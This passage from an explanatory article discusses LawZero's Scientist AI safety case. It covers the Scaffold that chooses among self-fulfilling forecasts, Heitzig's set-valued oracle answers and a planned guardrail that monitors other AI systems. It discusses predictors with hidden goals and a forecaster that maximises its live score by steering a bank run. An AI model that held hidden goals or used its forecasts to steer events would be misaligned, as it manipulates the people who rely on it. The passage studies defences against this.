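Nobody can calculate either factor in practice. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if they found none. Sampling is also hard, because a network with random weights almost never predicts well. The paper suggests borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics.

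A simpler result, which does not use C_bad, is that with enough computing power the Predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior. This does not show that a partly trained predictor is safe, so the bound is still necessary.

The safety case covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself. It leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, hostile queries, data chosen to steer the result, agents built on the Predictor, and groups of Predictors that interact. It also doesn't address whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard. The paper specifies what the text-sorting software must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

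### Choosing among self-consistent answers

A disinterested Predictor can estimate what each possible announcement about the bank would lead to. But 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if announced, so something still has to choose which one to announce.

Bengio and colleagues have the Scaffold make this choice using explicit criteria that people can audit. The Scaffold might choose the answer with the lowest predicted chance of harm. If the harmful event is a bank run, that answer is 10%. If no answer is self-consistent, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

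This moves the choice out of the network and into code that people can read, but they still have to agree on the criteria. One criterion on the paper's list, the gap between the announcement and the predicted result, can't decide between the three forecasts because the gap is zero for all of them. Harm is easy to identify in a bank run but much harder in an election, where voters disagree about which result would be harmful. A rule that chose the answer with the lowest expected error would restore the preference for predictable outcomes, though the preference would now be visible in the code.

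Heitzig proposes removing the oracle's choice between self-fulfilling answers by having it report a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In his example, the founder of a start-up asks an oracle how likely the company is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Announcing 0.1 makes the chance 0.1, and announcing 0.9 makes it 0.9. Announcing 0.8 also makes the chance 0.8, but a slightly different announcement would lead away from that value. If the oracle picks any one of these numbers, it makes a decision about the founder's future that her question gave it no grounds to make.

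Requiring only that the real chance fall inside the announced set is not enough. The set containing just 0.1 and the set containing just 0.9 both pass that test, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also passes, but it is useless.

Heitzig's stricter requirement is that the set must contain exactly those chances that could result if people acted on any part of it:

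C = { f(C′) : C′ is any part of C }

Here f(C′) is the chance of success when people act on C′. The parts include the empty set, which stands for no answer, so C always contains the chance of success when the oracle gives no answer. An oracle can find the smallest such set by starting with nothing and adding values:

1. Without an answer, the start-up's chance of success is 0.40, so 0.40 goes into the set.
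2. If people act on 0.40, the chance falls to 0.31, which goes in too.
3. If people act on 0.31 alone, the chance is 0.23. If they act on 0.31 and 0.40 together, it is 0.27. Both go in.
4. The process continues with every new combination, and the set also takes in any value that the results approach without reaching.

Adding a value never invalidates an earlier one, so the set only grows. An existing theorem guarantees a single smallest set, so the oracle has nothing to choose. When the answer doesn't affect the outcome, the set contains only the ordinary single probability.

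For the start-up, Heitzig calculates a set that contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered values up to 0.40. It excludes 0.8 and 0.9 because the process starts at 0.40 and moves down. He also offers a more even-handed version, which must include every self-consistent single answer and runs from 0.10 to 0.90.

### What a range costs the user

A set of scattered values is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be unbroken intervals. He proves that, under two main conditions, the interval runs from the chance without any announcement to the self-consistent value that someone would reach by repeatedly announcing a number and updating it. The first condition is that announcing a higher chance never lowers the real chance. The second is that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside those that its individual values would provoke.

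For the start-up, the smallest self-consistent interval is 0.10 to 0.40. If the oracle announces this interval, the real chance of success is about 0.22. The theorem does not cover this case, because in Heitzig's example uncertainty unsettles the founder and can push her reaction outside the permitted range. However, calculating the interval directly gives the same kind of answer.

But a range may not settle the user's decision. An investor who puts in $1 and gets back $4 if the start-up succeeds breaks even at a 25% chance of success. A forecast of 10% would justify staying out, and one of 80% or 90% would justify investing, but a range of 10% to 40% doesn't settle the choice. The even-handed range of 10% to 90% is less helpful still.

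The designs also lead to different outcomes for the bank. This table assumes that a run has a 30% chance without a forecast, and that depositors who see a range act on its midpoint:

| Design | Announced chance of a run | Actual chance of a run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecaster that maximises its live log score | 97.3% | 93.7% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 30% | 24.6% |
| Scaffold that picks the least harmful self-consistent answer | 10% | 10% |
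| Smallest self-consistent interval | 10% to 30% | 15.8% |

Every design affects the bank, and in this example the one that openly aims for safety is best for it. Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers will influence people, since people consult it to act on what they learn. He wants to stop the oracle from choosing the direction of that influence.

His rule still requires designers to choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one, and to decide whether to allow only intervals. A small error in estimating what would happen without an answer could also change the report greatly. If people act on the midpoint of a range, a start-up with a 79% chance of success without an announcement gets an interval of 10% to 79%, while one with an 81% chance gets 81% to 90%.

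Estimating people's reactions is difficult because only the announcement that the oracle actually makes has an observable result. Heitzig regards this as an open problem and suggests training a network to predict the outcome of each hypothetical announcement, while separate code searches for the smallest set. The network would then be scored only on accuracy, as long as training did not reward it for which set the search selected.

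Ranges may be more useful inside the guardrail. If the estimated chance of harm were a range, the Scaffold could take account of the top of the range when choosing whether to release the answer, withhold it or refer it to someone else.

### Progress by late 2026

These proposals have had little testing. Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment used one small network and fictional companies, and Heitzig illustrates his rule with calculations. He writes from outside LawZero but presents his work as complementary to Scientist AI, so his paper only partly criticises the design.

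LawZero announced the safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which describes it as a formal argument that rests on assumptions and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first use would be to monitor other companies' AI systems and block actions that are too likely to cause harm. Lu and Bengio recommend combining such a guardrail with independent checks, limits on what agents can access, and separate monitoring, so that safety doesn't depend on the Predictor alone.

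In The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, a LawZero employee says the organisation might work with companies such as Cohere to build its methods into their existing models. If this meant training those models further, the safety case would not directly apply, because it assumes a Predictor that does not start out as a language model. Bengio and colleagues do suggest retraining language models this way as an experiment, to test whether the method makes them safer and more accurate.
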